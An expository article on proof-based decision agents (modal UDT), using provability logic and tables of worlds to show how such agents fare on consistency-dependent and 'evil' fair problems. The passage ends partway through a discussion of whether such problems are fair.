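# When a decision problem has a definite outcome for every action but the agent cannot prove which

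## Decision problems as programs, and agents that choose by proof

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its actions. It usually assumes that the agent knows what each action would lead to, or at least how likely each result is. One branch of the subject instead treats the world and the agent as computer programs, gives the agent the source code of both, and leaves it to work out by formal proof what would follow from each action. Such an agent may be unable to prove what the outcomes are, even though the problem assigns exactly one outcome to each action and involves no chance.

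Interest in the difficulty grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong. A UDT agent picks an action by considering what would logically follow if its own program returned that action. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Dai left the task of working out these consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module", and Vladimir Slepnev then supplied an explicit algorithm that searches for proofs. Slepnev later restated the agent in provability logic, a small formal language for describing what is provable. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, used that form to establish what such agents can and cannot achieve.

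### A world that calls its agent

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case. A predictor sets two boxes before an agent. One holds 1,000 dollars. The other holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expects the agent to take both. Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the situation as a program U(), the world, which calls a second program A(), the agent. With the boxes renamed, it looks like this:

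```
def U():
    small = 1000
    big = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return big if A() == 1 else small + big
```

Action 1 means taking only the big box, and action 2 means taking both. The first call to A() serves as a perfect predictor because it runs the agent itself. The second call is the agent's actual choice, and U() returns the payoff.

The agent has the source code of U() and its own source code too. (A program can contain a complete description of its own text, a trick programmers call quining.) The agent can't find out what U() returns by running it, because U() begins by calling A(), which would run U() again, and neither would ever return. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the same regress between two players who each try to simulate the other. So the agent has to reason about the world from its source code,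 even though the world can run the agent. This is often easy. For example, you can derive "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000" from the program above without knowing anything about how A() works.

An agent can't always evaluate its actions by replacing the calls to A() in the program with 1, then with 2, and running each version. This fails in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), whose code looks nothing like the agent's but which computes the same answer. Replacing the visible call to the agent with a constant leaves agent2() unchanged, so the contents of the big box would seem not to depend on the choice, and taking both boxes would look better by 1,000 dollars. The agent therefore has to infer from the code which parts of the world program depend on its decision, as well as what the decision leads to.

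From here on, a decision problem is a description of a world with a slot for an agent. Filling the slot determines a single outcome. The problem's outcome mapping f gives, for each action i, the outcome f(i) that every agent taking that action actually receives. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, every program that returns 1 receives 1,000,000 and every program that returns 2 receives 1,000, so f(1) = 1,000,000 and f(2) = 1,000.

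Some problems have no such mapping. Barasz and colleagues mention a player that cooperates with every opponent except one program, X. A rewritten copy of X that makes all the same choices would do better against this player than X does. An outcome mapping exists only if agents that take the same action get the same outcome, regardless of how they chose it. A problem with this property is called *extensional*, or informally, fair.

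### Fixed by the problem, unknown to the agent

With an agent in the slot, U() has no inputs left, so its code determines its output, and the code of A() determines the action. Nesov argues that the agent still has something to find out, because it may be unable to work out a program's output even though the code determines it. The agent starts with some true statements and derives more, but it may never reach the ones it wants. Statements about its own action are a special case, because the agent makes them true or false by acting. So it needs conditionals such as "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000", which connect the action it controls to the outcome it cares about.

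Suppose action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. The problem is extensional. The value of f(1) is fixed at either 10 or 0 and is the same for every agent, but no agent with a realistic amount of time could determine which. A proof exists, since calculating the digit would prove the answer, but it is too long to carry out. For other questions, the agent's system contains no proof of either answer.

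In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2017) suggests that the "fair" deterministic problems are those in which every action logically implies some outcome and the agent can prove the implications. He adds that his approach obviously gives the right answer on exactly this class. But his description combines two separate conditions. The problem alone determines whether every action has a definite outcome, while whether the agent can prove what that outcome is also depends on the proof system it uses. An extensional problem meets the first condition but may fail the second.

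### What Peano Arithmetic proves, and what is true

The usual choice of system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include a rule of induction. This rule says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and by induction that x + y = y + x for all x and y. PA can also express claims about programs, because one can code program texts and their runs as numbers. "A() returns 1" then abbreviates a long sentence of arithmetic. One can code proofs in the same way, so PA also contains sentences about what PA proves. The notation □φ abbreviates the sentence "PA proves φ", ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ⊤ stands for a trivial truth.

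A sentence is true if it holds of the natural numbers, and provable if some finite chain of steps leads to it from the axioms. Some true sentences are not provable. The classic example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also uses, is Gödel's sentence asserting its own unprovability. PA does not prove it, and someone reasoning from outside PA can see that this makes it true.

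The results about proof-searching agents assume that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. For example, if PA proves that a program halts, the program halts. Hardly any mathematician doubts this assumption. *Consistency* is a weaker property: a theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥. Every sound theory is consistent, since ⊥ is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, adding the axiom □⊥ ("PA proves a contradiction") to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, because the axiom is false.

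No contradiction follows from this false axiom because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency. A program that checks every PA proof in turn and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 will run forever. PA can prove that the program has not stopped after a thousand steps, or after any other given number, but it does not prove that the program never stops. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A proof inside PA that PA is consistent would therefore be poor evidence of its consistency.

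Löb's theorem generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), then PA proves φ. Since PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but PA proves it only when it also proves φ. Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

Barasz and colleagues give an example in which Löb's theorem determines how a program behaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their program FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other, and let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves □φ → φ from the definition of FairBot, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. The two copies therefore cooperate, although mutual defection had seemed equally compatible with their definition.

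### An agent that tries the best outcome first

Slepnev's 2011 model removes the problem of limited computing time by giving both U() and A() a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can correctly tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, which no real computer can do. To find out whether a statement φ is provable in PA, the agent takes a program that lists all PA proofs and stops if it reaches a proof of φ, then asks the oracle whether that program stops. The model therefore doesn't need the limit on proof length that an earlier version needed. The digit of π is no longer a difficulty either, because the oracle can tell that a proof exists however long it is.

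The agent cannot ask the oracle what U() returns, because the oracle covers only ordinary programs, and U() and A() call the oracle themselves. Benja Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, notes that "this oracle program returns k" still translates into a sentence about numbers, so we can still use PA to reason about the agent and its world. The agent cannot learn anything that PA does not prove.

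Slepnev's original agent first applied a "chicken rule", which made it take any action PA proved it would not take. Otherwise, it looked for one provable payoff for each action and took the action with the highest payoff. The later version, *modal UDT*, has no chicken rule. Its designer lists the outcomes from best to worst, puts the actions in some order and names a default action. The agent then proceeds as follows.

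1. Starting with the best outcome, go through the actions in order. If PA proves "if I take action i, this outcome follows", take action i and stop.
2. If no action passes, repeat the search with the next best outcome, and so on down to the worst.
3. If no proof exists for any pair of action and outcome, take the default action.

Fallenstein's tutorial starts with a very simple problem, in which U() returns 10 if A() returns action 1, and 5 otherwise. Modal UDT first checks whether PA proves "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 10". PA proves this because it follows directly from the code of U(), so the agent ends its search after one query, takes action 1 and gets 10. Fallenstein makes action 2 the default, so the good result doesn't depend on the default.

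The "if … then" in the search is the ordinary conditional of logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. This looks alarming, because if an agent takes action 1, then every statement of the form "if it takes action 2, it gets X" is true, whether X is a million, nothing, or anything else. cousin_it claims that on fair problems such implications never lead the agent to a worse outcome, and leaves the proof as an exercise, but it is short enough to give here.

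Let j* be the best outcome that any action yields, let i* be an action that yields it, and suppose PA proves "if I take i*, outcome j* follows". Then the search stops at j* or earlier. It cannot stop earlier, at some better outcome j, because the agent would then have found a proof of "if I take action i, outcome j follows" and would take action i. Since PA is sound, the agent would get j, but no action yields anything better than j*. The search therefore stops at j*, perhaps with a different action from i*, and by soundness the agent gets j*.

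The argument uses a proof of the outcome of just one action, which must be one of the best. It still works if PA can't prove the outcomes of the other actions. But if PA can't prove the outcome of any of the best actions, the argument doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose well.

### Provability logic and the table of worlds

In the problem with payoffs 10 and 5, the relevant proof was easy to read off the code. For harder problems, it helps to reduce the programs to their logical structure and their references to provability, which we can express in Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL). Its formulas consist of letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, and □, which stands for provability in PA. As Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic.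 Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that a computer can always determine in finite time whether GL proves a given formula.

A₁ stands for "the agent takes action 1", U₁ for "the best outcome occurs", and so on. The code of U() translates into formulas that define each U in terms of the A's, and the agent's code translates into formulas that define each A in terms of the U's. In the agent's formulas, the U's appear only inside boxes, because the agent only checks what PA proves. In the formulas for U(), the A's can appear outside boxes, because U() runs the agent. For the 10-or-5 problem, the formulas for U() amount to U₁ ↔ A₁ and U₂ ↔ A₂.

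If the A's never occur inside a box in the definition of the problem, then the outcome depends only on which A is true, and GL proves this. Such a problem is *provably extensional*. If the A's do occur inside boxes, extensionality can fail. For example, a problem might give a reward only if □A₁ is true, that is, if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Consider one agent that takes action 1 unconditionally and another that takes it exactly if PA is consistent. Both take action 1, but PA proves this only of the first, so only the first gets the reward.

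The A's and the U's now define each other in a circle, and a circular definition may have no solution or more than one. No sentence p satisfies p ↔ ¬p, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. The fixed point theorem rules out both failures as long as p occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side. For any such formula φ(p), there is a formula ψ, not containing p, for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits the result to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who found it independently. The solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, by Löb's theorem. Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, whose solution is ¬□⊥, so it is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The theorem extends to several letters at once, and the agent refers to U() only inside boxes, so modal UDT has exactly one behaviour on each problem.

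One can work out that behaviour by hand using worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. ("World" is a logicians' term here and does not mean the program U().) Each formula without letters is either true or false at each world. The connectives work as usual, ⊥ is false everywhere, and □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no lower-numbered worlds, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. The formula □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. In general, □ⁿ⊥, with n boxes, is true at the worlds below n and false at the rest.

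Two facts link the row to arithmetic:

- PA proves a formula without letters exactly if the formula is true at every world.
- The formula is true of the natural numbers exactly if it is true at every world from some number on.

Both facts belong to the standard theory that Boolos uses for the fixed point theorem, and Barasz and colleagues call the underlying picture of GL models as chains of worlds a folk theorem. The second fact follows from the first. As n grows, □φ requires φ to hold at more worlds, so it can change from true to false once and never back. Every boxed formula, and every combination of boxed formulas, therefore settles on a value. □φ settles on "true" exactly if φ holds at all worlds. By the first fact, this means that PA proves φ, which is what □φ states. For example, ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, is false at world 0 and true from world 1 on, so it is true but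 not provable in PA. For formulas without letters, the wiki article *provability logic* mentions an algorithm that does the calculation in polynomial time.

Mutual definitions do not make the table circular, because the boxes at world n depend only on the rows above. One can fill in the boxes first, then read off the agent's action, and then the outcome.

If the agent in the 10-or-5 problem instead tries action 2 before action 1, its first query is whether PA proves "if I take action 2, I get 10", and its second is whether PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10".

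| World | □(action 2 → 10) | □(action 1 → 10) | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | false | true | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | false | true | 1 | 10 |
| 3 and later | false | true | 1 | 10 |

At world 0 both boxes are true by default. The agent acts on the first one, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. At world 1 the first box is false, because it requires "action 2 → 10" to hold at world 0, where the agent took action 2 and got 5. The second box requires "action 1 → 10" to hold at world 0, which it does because the agent did not take action 1 there. So the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. At world 2 and every later world, the first box is still false because of world 0 and the second is still true, so the agent again takes action 1 and gets 10.

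From world 1 on, the agent takes action 1, so in reality it takes action 1 and gets 10. But in world 0 it takes action 2, so PA does not prove that it takes action 1. The sentence "the agent takes action 1" has the same truth value as ¬□⊥ in every world, so the two are equivalent. This is because if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first query, and the agent would take action 2.

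In the original order, the first query is □(action 1 → 10), which is true in every row, including row 0, and PA proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the agent does not take action 2, and from that alone it proves "if I take action 2, I get 10". Fallenstein noticed this effect in a comment on cousin_it's post and called it harmless, since the agent already has the best outcome.

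Newcomb's problem takes one more row to settle. Suppose the agent goes through the outcomes in the order 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0, and tries action 1, taking only the big box, before action 2, taking both. It can get the top amount only by taking both boxes when the big one is full, which never happens in Slepnev's program. At world 0 the first query, "action 1 → 1,001,000", succeeds by default, so the agent takes action 1 and receives 1,000,000. This makes the implication false at world 0, so the query fails at world 1. The second query, "action 2 → 1,001,000", succeeds at world 1 because the agent did not take action 2 at world 0. The agent therefore takes both boxes at world 1 and receives 1,000. From world 2 on, both queries about the top amount fail, the search moves to 1,000,000, and "action 1 → 1,000,000" holds at every world. So in reality modal UDT takes only the big box and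 receives 1,000,000. PA does not prove that it will, but PA with the added axiom ¬□□⊥ does, where the axiom is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true at all the others.

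## A reward that depends on whether arithmetic is consistent

In the 10-or-5 problem and in Newcomb's problem, PA could prove the outcome of a best action, and modal UDT did as well as anyone could. Fallenstein mentions in passing a very simple problem where PA can't do this. There are two actions and two outcomes. Action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 gets it if PA is inconsistent. With U₁ for the better outcome and U₂ for the worse, the formulas are:

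- U₁ ↔ (A₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (A₂ ∧ □⊥)
- U₂ ↔ (A₁ ∧ □⊥) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬□⊥)

The problem is provably extensional. Its only boxed formula is □⊥, which doesn't mention the agent, so two agents that take the same action make the same right-hand side true. Since PA is consistent, the true mapping is f(1) = better and f(2) = worse.

PA proves neither half of this mapping. Take an agent that always chooses action 1. Substituting ⊤ for A₁ and ⊥ for A₂ reduces the formula for U₁ to ¬□⊥, so "this agent gets the better outcome" is the statement that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. For an agent that always chooses action 2, "this agent gets the worse outcome" is the same statement. PA doesn't prove its negation, □⊥, either, because □⊥ is false and PA is sound. Unlike the value of the distant digit of π, this mapping has no proof in PA of any length, so a halting oracle doesn't help.

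Doing well on this problem requires no reasoning, since an agent that always chooses action 1 gets the better outcome.

### Modal UDT takes the worse action

Modal UDT checks whether PA proves each of these statements, in order: "action 1 → better", "action 2 → better", "action 1 → worse", "action 2 → worse". It stops at the first one PA proves and takes the action in that statement. The table shows which statements are provable at each world.

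| World | □(1 → better) | □(2 → better) | □(1 → worse) | □(2 → worse) | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | worse |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | 2 | worse |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | 1 | better |
| 3 and later | false | false | false | true | 2 | worse |

At world 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets the worse outcome, because □⊥ is true there. "Action 1 → better" therefore fails from world 1 on. At world 1 the agent acts on "action 2 → better", which holds only because it did not take action 2 at world 0. It takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome again, because □⊥ is now false. At world 2 both implications with the better outcome have failed. "Action 1 → worse" still holds, because world 0 is the only earlier world with action 1, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the better outcome. This refutes "action 1 → worse"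 from world 3 on and leaves only "action 2 → worse", which no later world refutes. In reality, therefore, modal UDT takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome.

The agent acts on a short proof. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "action 1 → better", and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, and action 2 gets the worse outcome. This argument works within PA because it concerns only what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent. No matching argument exists for action 1, which the agent takes at world 0 with the worse outcome and at world 2 with the better one.

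The theorem correctly describes the outcome the agent receives, but it applies only to this agent. PA has not proved f(2) = worse, since that would also apply to the agent that always takes action 2, and for that agent the claim amounts to saying that PA is consistent.

The algorithm takes action 2 because that action provably leads to the worse of the two outcomes, which may seem perverse. It does so because it never compares an action whose outcome it has proved with one whose outcome it hasn't. A person with the same proof would switch to action 1, which can't be worse.

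### The search stops before the default

Fallenstein remarks that on this problem modal UDT proves nothing of the form "if I take action i, outcome j follows" and falls back on its default action, which may be the bad one. The agent can indeed take the bad action, but the table shows that this happens because its search stops at the fourth question, so it never uses its default.

World 0 is the only world where □⊥ is true, and the agent takes just one action there. It can take the other action only at worlds where PA is consistent, and there that action always has the same outcome. So whatever the order of the questions, PA proves an outcome for one of the two actions, and a search that covers both outcomes always finds a proof.

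The remark does fit a slightly different agent, one that leaves out the worst outcome and searches only for proofs that each action leads to the better one. Both searches fail from world 2 on, so the agent takes its default action and gets the better outcome if the default is action 1. Leaving out the worst outcome removes the perverse step, but the result now depends on a default that the designer chose without knowing which action was better.

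### Swapping the rewards

Now let action 1 get the better outcome if PA is *inconsistent*, and action 2 if PA is consistent. This reverses the true mapping from actions to outcomes, so action 2 is the right choice. The original modal UDT, with all four questions, behaves as follows.

| World | □(1 → better) | □(2 → better) | □(1 → worse) | □(2 → worse) | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
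| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | better |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | 1 | worse |
| 2 | false | true | false | true | 2 | better |
| 3 and later | false | true | false | false | 2 | better |

The agent takes action 2 again, and this time the choice is correct. The proof in PA starts as before, by showing that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent. Only the last step differs, because consistency now means action 2 gets the better outcome.

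The agent therefore makes the same choice even though a different action is now better. Its choice depends on the order in which it tries its actions, which the designer may have set arbitrarily, for example alphabetically. If modal UDT tries action 2 first in the original problem, it takes action 2 at worlds 0 and 1 and action 1 from world 2 on, and gets the better outcome. In each case it ends up with the action it tries second, because it takes the action it tries first at world 0.

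### Other sentences that PA cannot settle

Any sentence S that PA neither proves nor refutes can replace the consistency of PA as the condition. Action 1 then gets the better outcome if S is true, and action 2 gets it if S is false. For an agent that always takes action 1, "the better outcome occurs" is equivalent to S, so PA can't prove either entry of the mapping from actions to outcomes. How much PA can prove about modal UDT's actions depends on S.

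For example, let S be ¬□□⊥, which states that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. S is true, but it is false at worlds 0 and 1. With this S, modal UDT does run out of proofs.

| World | S | Implication the agent acts on | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 1 → better | 1 | worse |
| 1 | false | 2 → better | 2 | better |
| 2 | true | 2 → better | 2 | worse |
| 3 | true | 1 → worse | 1 | better |
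| 4 and later | true | none | default | better if the default is action 1, otherwise worse |

By world 4, each action has occurred with each outcome, so all four implications have permanently failed. Fallenstein's description is correct in this case. The same holds for any larger number of boxes in S.

One can treat many conditions this way. *On the nonexistence of certain normal forms in the logic of provability* (2014) restates the result that every formula built only from ⊥, the connectives and boxes is equivalent to a Boolean combination of the statements ¬□ⁿ⊥. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, describes this normal form theorem as one of the oldest results in provability logic. For a condition expressed by such a formula, a single row of worlds determines what the agent does.

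Other sentences of arithmetic need not fit into a row. In *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations*, Icard and Joosten (2012) studied provability logic when the letters may stand only for sentences from a chosen set. They obtained the logic of worlds in a line for several natural theories and sets of sentences with a well-understood meaning. When the letters may stand for any sentence, the worlds must be allowed to branch, with □φ true at a world if φ is true at every world below it.

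A tree of five worlds is enough to produce a condition that leaves modal UDT with no proofs, whichever way round the rewards are:

- Two bottom worlds have nothing below them, and S is true at one and false at the other. Every boxed formula is true at both, so the agent takes action 1 at both. It gets the better outcome at one and the worse at the other.
- Two middle worlds each have both bottom worlds below them, and S is again true at one and false at the other. "Action 1 → better" has failed, but "action 2 → better" holds because the agent takes action 2 at neither bottom world. So it takes action 2 at both middle worlds, once with each outcome.
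- The top world has the other four below it. Each action has occurred with each outcome, so all four implications fail and the agent takes its default.

Swapping the rewards exchanges the outcomes within each pair of worlds and leaves everything else as it was.

The step from the tree to arithmetic uses Solovay's 1976 theorem, the harder half of the match between GL and PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Provability Logic* uses the theorem to obtain a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. Here the same method applies to the formula stating that PA proves at least one of the eight implications, four for each version of the rewards. This formula is false at the top world, so GL does not prove it, and by Solovay's theorem there is a sentence S for which PA does not prove it either. For this S, if PA proved any of the eight implications, PA would also prove that it had done so, and the formula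 would follow. So PA proves none of them.

With this S, modal UDT takes the same default action in both versions of the problem, and that action is right in exactly one of them. Leaving the worst outcome out of the search makes no difference, because there is no proof to find.

### How much the agent can prove

Modal UDT may therefore prove an outcome for none of its actions (as with ¬□□⊥), for only one (as with the consistency of PA), or for all of them (as in Newcomb's problem). Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* provides terms for describing these cases. The post was written to answer, from outside an agent, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

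Fallenstein answers that action i *leads to* outcome j if PA proves "if the agent takes action i, outcome j follows" and does not prove that the agent avoids action i. If PA does prove that the agent avoids action i, Fallenstein says there are "not enough counterfactuals", because no possible world is left in which the agent takes the action. If PA proves no outcome for the action, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because the action has different outcomes in different worlds.

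An agent and its problem are together *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. They are *sufficiently informative* if they are fully informative or if PA proves, for at least one action, that it yields the best outcome on the list. The second condition covers the 10-or-5 problem with action 1 tried first, where PA proves that the agent never takes action 2.

| Problem | Action 1 | Action 2 | Informative? | Result for modal UDT |
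|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | fully | 1,000,000 |
| Action 1 better if PA is consistent | ambiguous | worse | no | worse |
| The same with rewards swapped | ambiguous | better | sufficiently | better |
| Action 1 better if ¬□□⊥ | ambiguous | ambiguous | no | depends on the default |

Fallenstein shows that modal UDT is optimal, in a certain sense, whenever the pair is sufficiently informative. It gets either the best outcome on the list or the best that any of its actions leads to. Fallenstein calls the result "rather trivial", which it is, because the standard of comparison uses the same proofs as the agent. The result is useful for flagging problems where modal UDT may choose badly. In the consistency problem, action 1 is ambiguous under the definition, so there was no reason to expect modal UDT to choose well.

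The warning can also fail to appear when it should. Fallenstein announces an example in the same post, but a small change to the consistency problem also produces one. Suppose action 2 always gives 5, and action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The problem is still provably extensional, with f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 5. Modal UDT tries action 1 first, so at world 0 it takes action 1 and gets 0. At world 1 it takes action 2, because "action 2 → 10" has not failed yet, and gets 5. From world 2 on, neither action provably gives 10 and "action 1 → 5" has failed at world 0, so the agent acts on "action 2 → 5" and gets 5.

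The agent then takes action 1 only in world 0, where it gets 0. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" but does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. By Fallenstein's definition, action 1 leads to 0, action 2 leads to 5, the pair is fully informative, and action 2 is optimal, even though any agent that actually takes action 1 gets 10.

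## A fair problem built against the agent that faces it

Modal UDT fails the consistency problem only because of the order in which it tries its actions, and it succeeds if that order is reversed. But even a better-designed agent cannot get the best available outcome on every fair problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone had posted on LessWrong by May 2012, shows that for any decision theory, one can write down a fair problem on which it does worse than some very simple rival.

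### Newcomb's problem with someone else's prediction

The argument was first made against timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed and which is related to UDT. A TDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of every copy of its reasoning, including a copy inside a predictor, so in Newcomb's problem it takes only the big box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which is older and more standard, an agent considers only what its act causes. The boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, so a CDT agent takes both and gets 1,000 dollars.

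In drnickbone's variant, the predictor announces that before the player came in, it simulated this same problem as faced by a TDT agent. It put 1,000,000 dollars in the big box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if it took both. The small box holds 1,000 dollars as usual. A TDT player can prove that its decision matches the simulated one, so it takes only the big box and gets 1,000,000 dollars. Any other player can follow the same reasoning, conclude that the big box is full, and take both boxes for 1,001,000 dollars. The problem works the same way with any amount up to 1,000,000 dollars in the small box, so the other players could get up to twice as much as the TDT player.

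The post counts the variant as fair because everyone who takes the big box alone gets 1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets 1,001,000. For contrast, the post gives an openly unfair problem in which the predictor leaves the big box empty whenever it detects that the player runs TDT. Two players who take the same boxes can then get different amounts.

A second problem deals with agents that try to escape by choosing at random. There are ten boxes, one of which contains 1,000,000 dollars, and the player may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put the money in the box that agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. If the agent favours some boxes, another box has a probability below 10% and gets the money. The agent therefore does best by choosing evenly, which makes all ten boxes tie, puts the money in box 1,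 and gives the agent a 10% chance of winning. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1 with certainty. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance arbitrarily small. The rule for ties matters because if the predictor broke ties at random, the other agents would have to guess too.

### Building the problem in provability logic

Both problems contain the result of simulating themselves, and it isn't obvious that such a description makes sense. In a post dated January 2015, though with comments going back to November 2014, Fallenstein showed that it does. He turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about provability logic and called the resulting problems "evil".

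In this setting, a decision theory T is a list of formulas T₁, T₂ and so on, one for each action, where Tᵢ is true exactly when the theory takes action i. GL proves that exactly one of these formulas holds. As before, outcomes appear in the formulas only inside boxes. Modal UDT is one such list. The theory that always takes action 1 is another, with ⊤ for action 1 and ⊥ for the rest.

Given any T, with at least two actions and two outcomes, the construction goes as follows.

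1. Write a template with two slots, a for the action of the agent who actually faces the problem and b for the action of some second agent. The best outcome occurs if the two actions differ, and the second-best if they agree: U₁ ↔ ¬(a ↔ b) and U₂ ↔ (a ↔ b). No other outcome ever occurs.
2. Work out what T does when its own action fills both slots, and call the answer B. It has to satisfy Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(U₁, U₂, …) for each action i, with the U's taken from the template with B in both slots. This is circular, but the fixed point theorem guarantees exactly one solution.
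3. Fix B in the second slot for good and leave the first slot open.

Here a ↔ b means that the two agents agree about every action. The finished problem has one slot, like any other decision problem. If T fills it, T's action is B, because the condition in step 2 is the one that defines T's behaviour on the finished problem. T therefore agrees with B and gets the second-best outcome, while any agent that in fact acts differently gets the best.

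B is easy to find. With B in both slots, "the two actions agree" is trivially true, so T faces a world in which the second-best outcome occurs whatever T does. B is the action T takes in that world, so replacing U₁ with ⊥ and U₂ with ⊤ in T's formulas gives B. For example, if T always takes action 1, then B is action 1 and the evil problem rewards every other action. Modal UDT solves that problem easily.

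The evil problem is provably extensional even though T's choice is written into it. B is a fixed formula before any agent faces the problem, and although B may contain boxes, the letters for the actual agent's action occur only outside them. If the problem instead compared each agent with a simulation of that same agent, every deterministic agent would match its simulation and get the second-best outcome, and no theory would do better than any other.

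### Modal UDT on its own evil problem

Now let T be modal UDT using PA, with two actions and two outcomes, that tries action 1 first. The queries are the same four as in the consistency problem.

| World | □(1 → better) | □(2 → better) | □(1 → worse) | □(2 → worse) | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | 1 | worse |
| 1 | false | true | true | true | 2 | worse |
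| 2 and later | false | false | true | true | 1 | worse |

The first two rows match those of the consistency problem, so both implications with the better outcome have failed by world 2. At that world, the agent again acts on "action 1 → worse". This time nothing can refute that implication, because the agent always agrees with itself and so gets the worse outcome at every world. The agent therefore takes action 1 in reality.

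So f(1) is the worse outcome and f(2) is the better one. An agent that always takes action 2 wins. The next table compares the two agents that always take the same action.

| World | Modal UDT's action | Outcome if the agent always takes 1 | Outcome if the agent always takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | worse | better |
| 1 | 2 | better | worse |
| 2 and later | 1 | worse | better |

World 1 is the only exception, but PA proves a statement only if it holds at every world, so PA proves neither f(1) = worse nor f(2) = better. Both statements amount to "modal UDT takes action 1 on this problem", so the agent cannot prove a fact about its own action.

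World 1 is the only world where □□⊥ is true and □⊥ is false. The sentence "modal UDT takes action 1" is false only in that world, so it is equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. This is □φ → φ with □⊥ as φ. It is true because PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem, PA would prove it only if PA also proved □⊥, which it doesn't.

Reordering the actions doesn't help here, although it did in the consistency problem. If modal UDT tries action 2 first, it takes action 2, and the evil problem built against that version rewards action 1. Changing the default doesn't help either, because the search always finds a proof before modal UDT reaches the default.

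A stronger proof system doesn't let an agent escape its own evil problem either. As the first section showed, if a sound system proves the outcome of a best action, modal UDT using that system gets the best outcome. On its own evil problem it never does. So whatever true axioms one adds to PA, the strengthened agent has an evil problem of its own whose best action it can't prove to be best. (For a fair problem chosen in advance, though, some true axioms do restore the best outcome.)

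For each theory, the theorem provides a problem that defeats it, but the problem may differ from theory to theory. The theorem also doesn't show that the winning agent is better in general. The agent that always takes action 2 beats modal UDT here, but it does badly on any problem that rewards action 1, including Newcomb's problem with the actions numbered as before.

### Is it fair to build a problem around one theory?

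Several readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* thought its problems were unfair. One commenter wrote that anyone can invent a counterexample to a theory by naming the theory in the problem, and that even a theory that picks the alphabetically first option wins if a predictor rewards it for being that theory. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* made the same point by imagining a world in which a proton beam destroys any physical instance of a certain algorithm as soon as it starts to run. This commenter thought the case against UDT would work against any algorithm.

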